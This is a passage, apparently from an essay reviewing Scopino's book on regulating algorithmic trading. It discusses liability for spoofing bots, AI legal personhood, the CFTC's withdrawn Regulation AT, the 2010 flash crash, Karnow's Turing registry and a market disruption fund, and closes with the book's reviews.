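He suggests that a mixture of these methods might work best. Wash trading is fairly easy to prohibit with a simple rule, because a firm can check whether it is on both sides of a trade. Spoofing is harder, because it depends on the purpose of an order. A bottom-up system would need someone to decide which simulated behaviour to penalise, so these methods are better understood as ways for a firm to take care than as substitutes for its responsibility.

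The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White go further. They argue that artificial agents are too independent to be mere tools and should be "dependent legal persons", as companies and children are. A dependent person has legal rights but needs someone else to exercise some or all of them. They also argue that an agent controlling money could pay a fine, and that engineers could design it to change its behaviour when threatened with punishment.

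Scopino replies that trading bots are unlikely to own anything and do not seem self-aware enough to fear punishment or understand blame, though he accepts that this could change. His point about property is already less secure, because the laws of several US states allow AI systems to operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight, as Gervais and Nay note in *The Phantom Agent* (2026).

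Even so, giving the bot its own bank account would not solve much. If Dan put $10,000 in the account and the bot caused $5 million of losses, making the bot the only defendant would protect Dan. The threat of a fine would affect a learning system only if someone had built the fine into its goals. It is simpler to fine Dan and let him decide how to change the software.

Gervais and Nay also reject personhood, but they disagree with Scopino about intent. They argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold a human or company responsible for it. Relevant factors include how much initiative the system showed, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, and whether anyone can explain its behaviour. They would also accept a lower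 threshold for finding intent in high-risk fields, including finance.

In Carla's case, this might support a civil spoofing claim against her firm without proof that any employee wanted the decoys. That would close more of the gap than negligence does. But it would also label a careful firm a deliberate wrongdoer, and it conflicts with Scopino's reading of current law, in which every part of a company's guilty mind must come from a human. Gervais and Nay limit the danger by letting the same conduct count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Scopino's standard is easier to defend for finding careless firms. Gervais and Nay argue that fault-based rules will often be inadequate for opaque, adaptive systems, and this criticism is strongest where harm occurs despite reasonable care.

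### What regulators did with these ideas

Several of Scopino's proposals respond to the CFTC's 2013 Concept Release, a consultation with 124 questions. The CFTC asked whether to register firms that use automated systems and the software companies that supply those systems, and how to identify algorithms.

The agency followed it in December 2015 with a proposed rule, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), and revised the proposal in 2016. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains that the rule would have required firms at several stages of a transaction to install controls that check orders before they reach the market. Some firms trading their own money would also have had to register as floor traders, much as Scopino had suggested. More controversially, the CFTC could have asked to see algorithmic traders' source code, which the Columbia article had not proposed.

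The industry objected strongly to the rules. According to the Federal Register's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), commenters called them too prescriptive, warned of overlapping risk controls, and said the benefits did not justify the costs. Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, also thought that fixed controls would not keep up with technology, and he considered the registration requirement one of the proposal's fatal flaws. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reports that the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal on 25 June 2020. Scopino's book came out about three months later.

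On the same day, the commissioners proposed the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which they adopted that December. The principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent and limit disruptions, to check electronic orders before they trade, and to notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Mondaq's *CFTC Considers New Approach to Regulation of Electronic Trading* notes that the principles do not single out algorithmic trading. SRZ's *CFTC Actions on Automated Trading* (2020) explains that they also do not apply directly to traders. JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* reports that Commissioner Rostin Behnam doubted that the principles changed anything.

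Behnam's doubt seems justified for the accountability gap. An order-size limit can stop a program that suddenly tries to sell 50,000 contracts, but not one that manipulates prices with ordinary-sized orders. The objections to Regulation AT are weaker against Scopino's negligence standard, which would let firms choose their own controls. But the same objections could arise once the CFTC wrote detailed best practices.

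The agency's staff were similarly cautious about AI in a December 2024 advisory. They reminded exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI, and added no new ones. This is consistent with Scopino's use of Regulation 166.3, but the advisory does not address an unregistered firm like Dan's.

The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written trading software for the spoofer Navinder Sarao, tested the responsibility of programmers. Prosecutors charged him in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At his trial in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy and the jury could not agree on the other charges, which prosecutors then dropped. A programmer may know what a function does without knowing why a customer wants it. Scopino's proposals would allow background checks on some programmers and civil cases against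 careless ones, without proof that they joined a crime. But Thakkar would have counted as a principal only if Sarao's trading operation had been required to register.

The European Union has gone much further towards the system Scopino wants. Under its MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, firms using high-frequency techniques need authorisation even if they trade only their own money. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and notify their regulator. Brokers that give clients direct electronic access must vet those clients and monitor their trading, and transaction reports identify the algorithms responsible for trades. The European rules show that duties like these are workable in large markets, but settling the American objection about cost would require evidence of how much manipulation and disruption the duties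 prevent.

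## Flash crashes, ways to pay for them, and the book's reviews

Scopino's negligence standard would excuse a firm that took reasonable care, even if its software did great damage. In chapter 17, *Flash Events* (2020), he discusses market crashes, which can cause large losses with nobody clearly to blame. He considers insurance and a compensation fund to cover such losses.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

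On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and regained much of the loss within minutes. Prices had been falling all day because of the debt crisis in Greece, and buyers of E-mini S&P 500 futures had become scarce. The table uses Eastern times and follows the official account by CFTC and SEC staff, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises.

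| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts. The price falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
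| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares and funds trade at absurd prices before most return to normal. |

The seller wanted to hedge shares it already owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using human traders and algorithms that accounted for price and time.

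Volume was a bad guide to how much selling the market could absorb. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the algorithm sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared. The official account calls this back-and-forth trading a "hot-potato" effect.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. A trader who had worked at a large E-mini firm told the Senate Banking Committee that the firm withdrew its orders because it did not trust its data and had no obligation to stay. Some of the remaining bids were "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that dealers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. Korsmo (2013), in *High-Frequency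 Trading*, notes that shares in the consultancy Accenture dropped from $40 to a penny in seconds and recovered just as quickly. According to the SEC, more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds temporarily lost over half their price.

That evening, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 level.

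In another flash event, on 24 August 2015, the E-mini fell 5 percent before the stock market opened. This was the most its rules allowed, and trading paused from 9:25 to 9:30. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC report, records that SPY, a heavily traded fund tracking the same index, then opened 5.2 percent below its previous close. The five-minute pause in futures trading had not reversed the fall, although prices had steadied after a five-second pause in 2010.

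### Speed, interconnectedness and complexity

In the headings of chapter 17, Scopino describes financial markets as fast moving, interconnected and complex, and pairs complexity with fragility. The 2010 crash illustrates all three. The E-mini's last 1.7 percent fall took 15 seconds, too little time for a person to find out whether any news justified it. Traders who bought cheap E-mini contracts sold matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Programs that each followed a fairly ordinary strategy together made the fall worse, because the selling algorithm responded to other programs' activity by selling faster.

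In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during regular stock market hours that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. The intermediaries, who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers and include the high-frequency traders, together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. They had never been willing to hold as much as the company was selling, at least without a large fall in price, so the crash did not require a malfunction.

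### Losses without a wrongdoer

Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The official explanation also accounts for the crash without Navinder Sarao's spoofing.

The mutual fund company is the most obvious candidate for blame because it sold quickly, in a nervous market, with an algorithm that ignored price. But even if it was careless, it might owe nothing under the negligence standard Scopino set out in 2015. That standard concerns failures to stop software from breaking the rules, and a large hedging sale does not in itself break any.

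Yadav's *The Failure Of Liability In Modern Markets* argues that liability also has a practical limit, because small errors in automated markets can cause losses too large for any single firm to pay. She thinks strict liability would be a poor signal of misconduct, since predictive algorithms inevitably make mistakes and firms would be liable too often.

Suppose Farah owns 100 shares worth $40 each and has a standing order to sell if the price drops sharply. In the crash, her broker sells them at $20. Fifteen minutes later the price is back at $40, and she has lost $2,000. The trade stands because $20 is only 50 percent below the earlier price. If the shares had sold at $15, the exchanges would have cancelled the trade and she would have them back.

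### Insurance and the Turing registry

Ordinary liability insurance would not help Farah, because it pays only when someone proves that the insured person is legally responsible. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed AI*, designed a scheme without that requirement because he expected networks of interacting programs to cause harm that courts could not trace to a responsible person. Under the doctrine of proximate cause, a court decides which of the events that contributed to an injury someone should answer for, largely by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Karnow thought this would fail when many programs, written by many people, changed and interacted unpredictably.

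His "Turing registry", named after the mathematician Alan Turing, would work in four steps:

1. A developer submits a program, and the registry assesses how likely it is to behave dangerously.
2. The developer pays a premium, which is higher for programs that are more intelligent and act more independently.
3. The registry gives the program an encrypted certificate, and other computer systems admit only certified programs.
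4. If a certified program is involved in causing harm, the registry pays, without asking about fault or proximate cause.

One of his examples is a travel program that reserves five floors of a hotel at Christmas as a precaution. The hotel would need to show that the program was involved, but not that its developer should have foreseen the booking.

Karnow also anticipated that programs would rewrite themselves until nobody could tell which ones the registry had certified, so he proposed attaching the certificate to the messages that programs send. This would suit a futures exchange, since an order is already a message, and would avoid some of the relabelling that Scopino's identifiers for learning systems would need.

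The premiums fit flash crashes less well. The selling algorithm of May 2010 followed a very simple rule, so a registry that charged more for more intelligent programs would have rated it a low risk. Its danger came from the size of the order, the lack of a price limit and the state of the market. Karnow accepted that a program's environment matters as much as the program, but an insurer would have to predict that environment years ahead.

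Requiring proof that a program was involved would also exclude very few claims. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that some 250 firms traded E-mini futures between 2 and 3 o'clock that afternoon. Many of their programs had some effect on the price, so the registry could face claims from much of the market at once. Karnow suggested limiting payments to immediate damage, or capping them for each program, site or event. A cap would keep the registry solvent but leave more people uncompensated.

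Chapter 17 discusses the registry together with robot insurance and, judging by Scopino's index, refers often to Ryan Calo. Calo has suggested elsewhere that robot owners carry insurance. For trading, that would mean charging the firm that runs a bot, which seems better than charging only the developer because the firm chooses the order size and price limits.

### A market disruption fund

Scopino spends nine pages at the end of the chapter on a market disruption fund, more than on any other response. The index lists negligence near the start of that discussion and Turing at the end, so he probably relates the fund to both. Public descriptions of the book do not cover who would pay into the fund, what would trigger a payment or who could claim.

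Yadav has proposed a fund with the same name, although it is unclear whether Scopino's follows hers. Markets Media's *Is It Time to Revamp Market Policing?* (2016) explains that exchanges and other trading venues would contribute to Yadav's fund. After a disruption, the fund would pay first from the reserve of the venue at fault and then from the common pool. She modeled it on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and charges banks according to their size and risk. Each venue would have a reason to watch the others because its own money would be at stake.

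Any such scheme has to price rare events. If a crash causes $1 billion in valid claims and happens once every 20 years, the fund needs $50 million a year. If crashes actually come every ten years, it needs $100 million a year, and one or two past crashes cannot show which estimate is right. At $50 million a year, the fund would have only $150 million if the first crash came in year three. Lior finds in *Innovating Liability* that premiums for emerging technologies in general are hard to estimate because the technologies are new. Crashes pose a further problem because most of the claims arrive at once.

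Compensation can also make people less careful. A firm that pays the same premium with or without a price limit on its algorithm saves nothing by adding one. The remedy is to charge careless firms more. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) points to car insurers' discounts for safe driving and suggests tying AI premiums to safety standards and certification. But certification works only if the certifier is strict, and AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that certifiers tend to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. Karnow's registry is partly protected from this because it would have to cover the losses caused by its own mistakes.

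Deciding who counts as a victim may be harder still. A bank depositor has a known balance, but Farah's loss depends on what her shares were "really" worth when she sold. The person who bought them for $20 also gained the $2,000 she lost, and much of the damage in a flash crash consists of transfers like this. Korsmo writes that more than $500 billion of market value disappeared in under five minutes, but investors who did nothing had recovered most of their losses by 3 o'clock.

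Cancelling more trades would return Farah's shares without a fund. But it would hurt a buyer who had already sold matching futures as a hedge, and the official report found that uncertainty about cancellations made firms less willing to trade in a crisis. A fund could pay Farah and let the buyer keep the shares, which is probably the best argument for having one. It would be easiest to defend as a limited scheme for retail customers. Korsmo argues that many of the main risks of high-frequency trading fall first on the traders and other sophisticated firms, which can price them into their business.

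Ordinary investors might still pay for the fund through higher trading fees. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a similar concern that strict liability for AI companies could make insurance so expensive that the rule harms the people it should protect.

### Speed bumps and a tax

Preventing crashes would avoid most of these difficulties. Chapter 15 ends with three pages on a tax and on speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays in handling orders. Scopino presents them as alternative solutions to spoofing, but both might also affect crashes.

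A delay on cancellations would leave a spoofer's large orders exposed to other traders for longer. It would also expose honest market makers, who would probably respond by offering worse prices. In a crash, a delay of a few milliseconds would hardly affect a sale lasting 20 minutes.

Longer interruptions have a mixed record. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's automatic slowdowns for individual shares occurred at up to nearly 100 times their normal rate, but share prices still collapsed. The five-second futures pause worked better, perhaps because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, whereas when trading in a share slows in New York, it can continue elsewhere. Regulators soon introduced five-minute pauses across all US markets for shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes.

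A tax on completed trades would barely affect spoofing, because the deceptive orders are rarely filled. Spoofers would have to pay a charge on cancelled orders, and just over $3 for each of Michael Coscia's large orders would have wiped out his profit. But market makers also cancel orders constantly and would pay the same charge.

A trading tax would have fallen heavily on the hot-potato trading of 2010. An E-mini contract then represented about $53,000 of shares, and its smallest price movement was worth $12.50. A tax of 0.01 percent, or about $5.30, would have taken more than 40 percent of the gain from one such movement. It might have stopped some of the churning that made the selling algorithm speed up, but it might also have kept away the firms that bought the first contracts. Evidence from real taxes is limited. France's 2012 tax on share purchases reduced trading without clearly making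 prices steadier, but it exempted positions closed the same day and so did not apply to most high-frequency trading.

### Reviews and endorsements

The investment manager Mark Rzepczynski reviewed the book for CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals (*Book Review*, 2021). He called the first half a good primer for readers new to futures regulation and praised the clear prose and examples. But he found the writing highly technical, like a law review article, and thought its 470-plus pages could have been condensed. He also wanted the book to draw on market microstructure, the study of how trading rules and traders' behaviour shape prices and liquidity.

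The complaint about length partly reflects what Rzepczynski was looking for. A practitioner who wants to know where execution is heading does not need the long chapter on legal definitions that a law student might. The complaint about microstructure is more serious, because Scopino promises "policy solutions" in the introduction. Choosing between a fund, a pause and a tax depends on why liquidity disappears, which Kirilenko and colleagues studied.

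Rzepczynski is less reliable on the main proposal. He writes that Scopino would regulate algo bots as a category of market participant "no different from floor traders". In the Columbia article, Scopino proposes registering the firms and people behind the bots, and mentions anything like registration for the software itself only as a later possibility.

The "Reviews" section of the publisher's page for Scopino's book quotes Rzepczynski, but not his criticisms, alongside seven endorsements, most of them from law professors. Frank Partnoy of Berkeley calls the book "comprehensive and definitive, yet accessible". James Kwak, co-author of a book on the 2008 financial crisis, says it should become the definitive analysis of how robots can upset markets. Ramsi Woodcock of the University of Kentucky suggests it may be the most engaging book on derivatives regulation ever written.

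The book's front matter also includes endorsements, which are not independent assessments. In the Columbia article, Scopino thanks one endorser, Andrew Verstein of UCLA, for commenting on drafts. The index entry for another, Tom Lin of Temple University, points to the discussion of the disruption fund. Such connections are normal in a small field, but they make Rzepczynski's mixed verdict more informative.

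Woodcock also predicted that the book would become the leading source in its field. Cambridge's page shows only six works citing it, which gives little support to that prediction so far. However, such counts often miss American law reviews, where much of the relevant scholarship appears.
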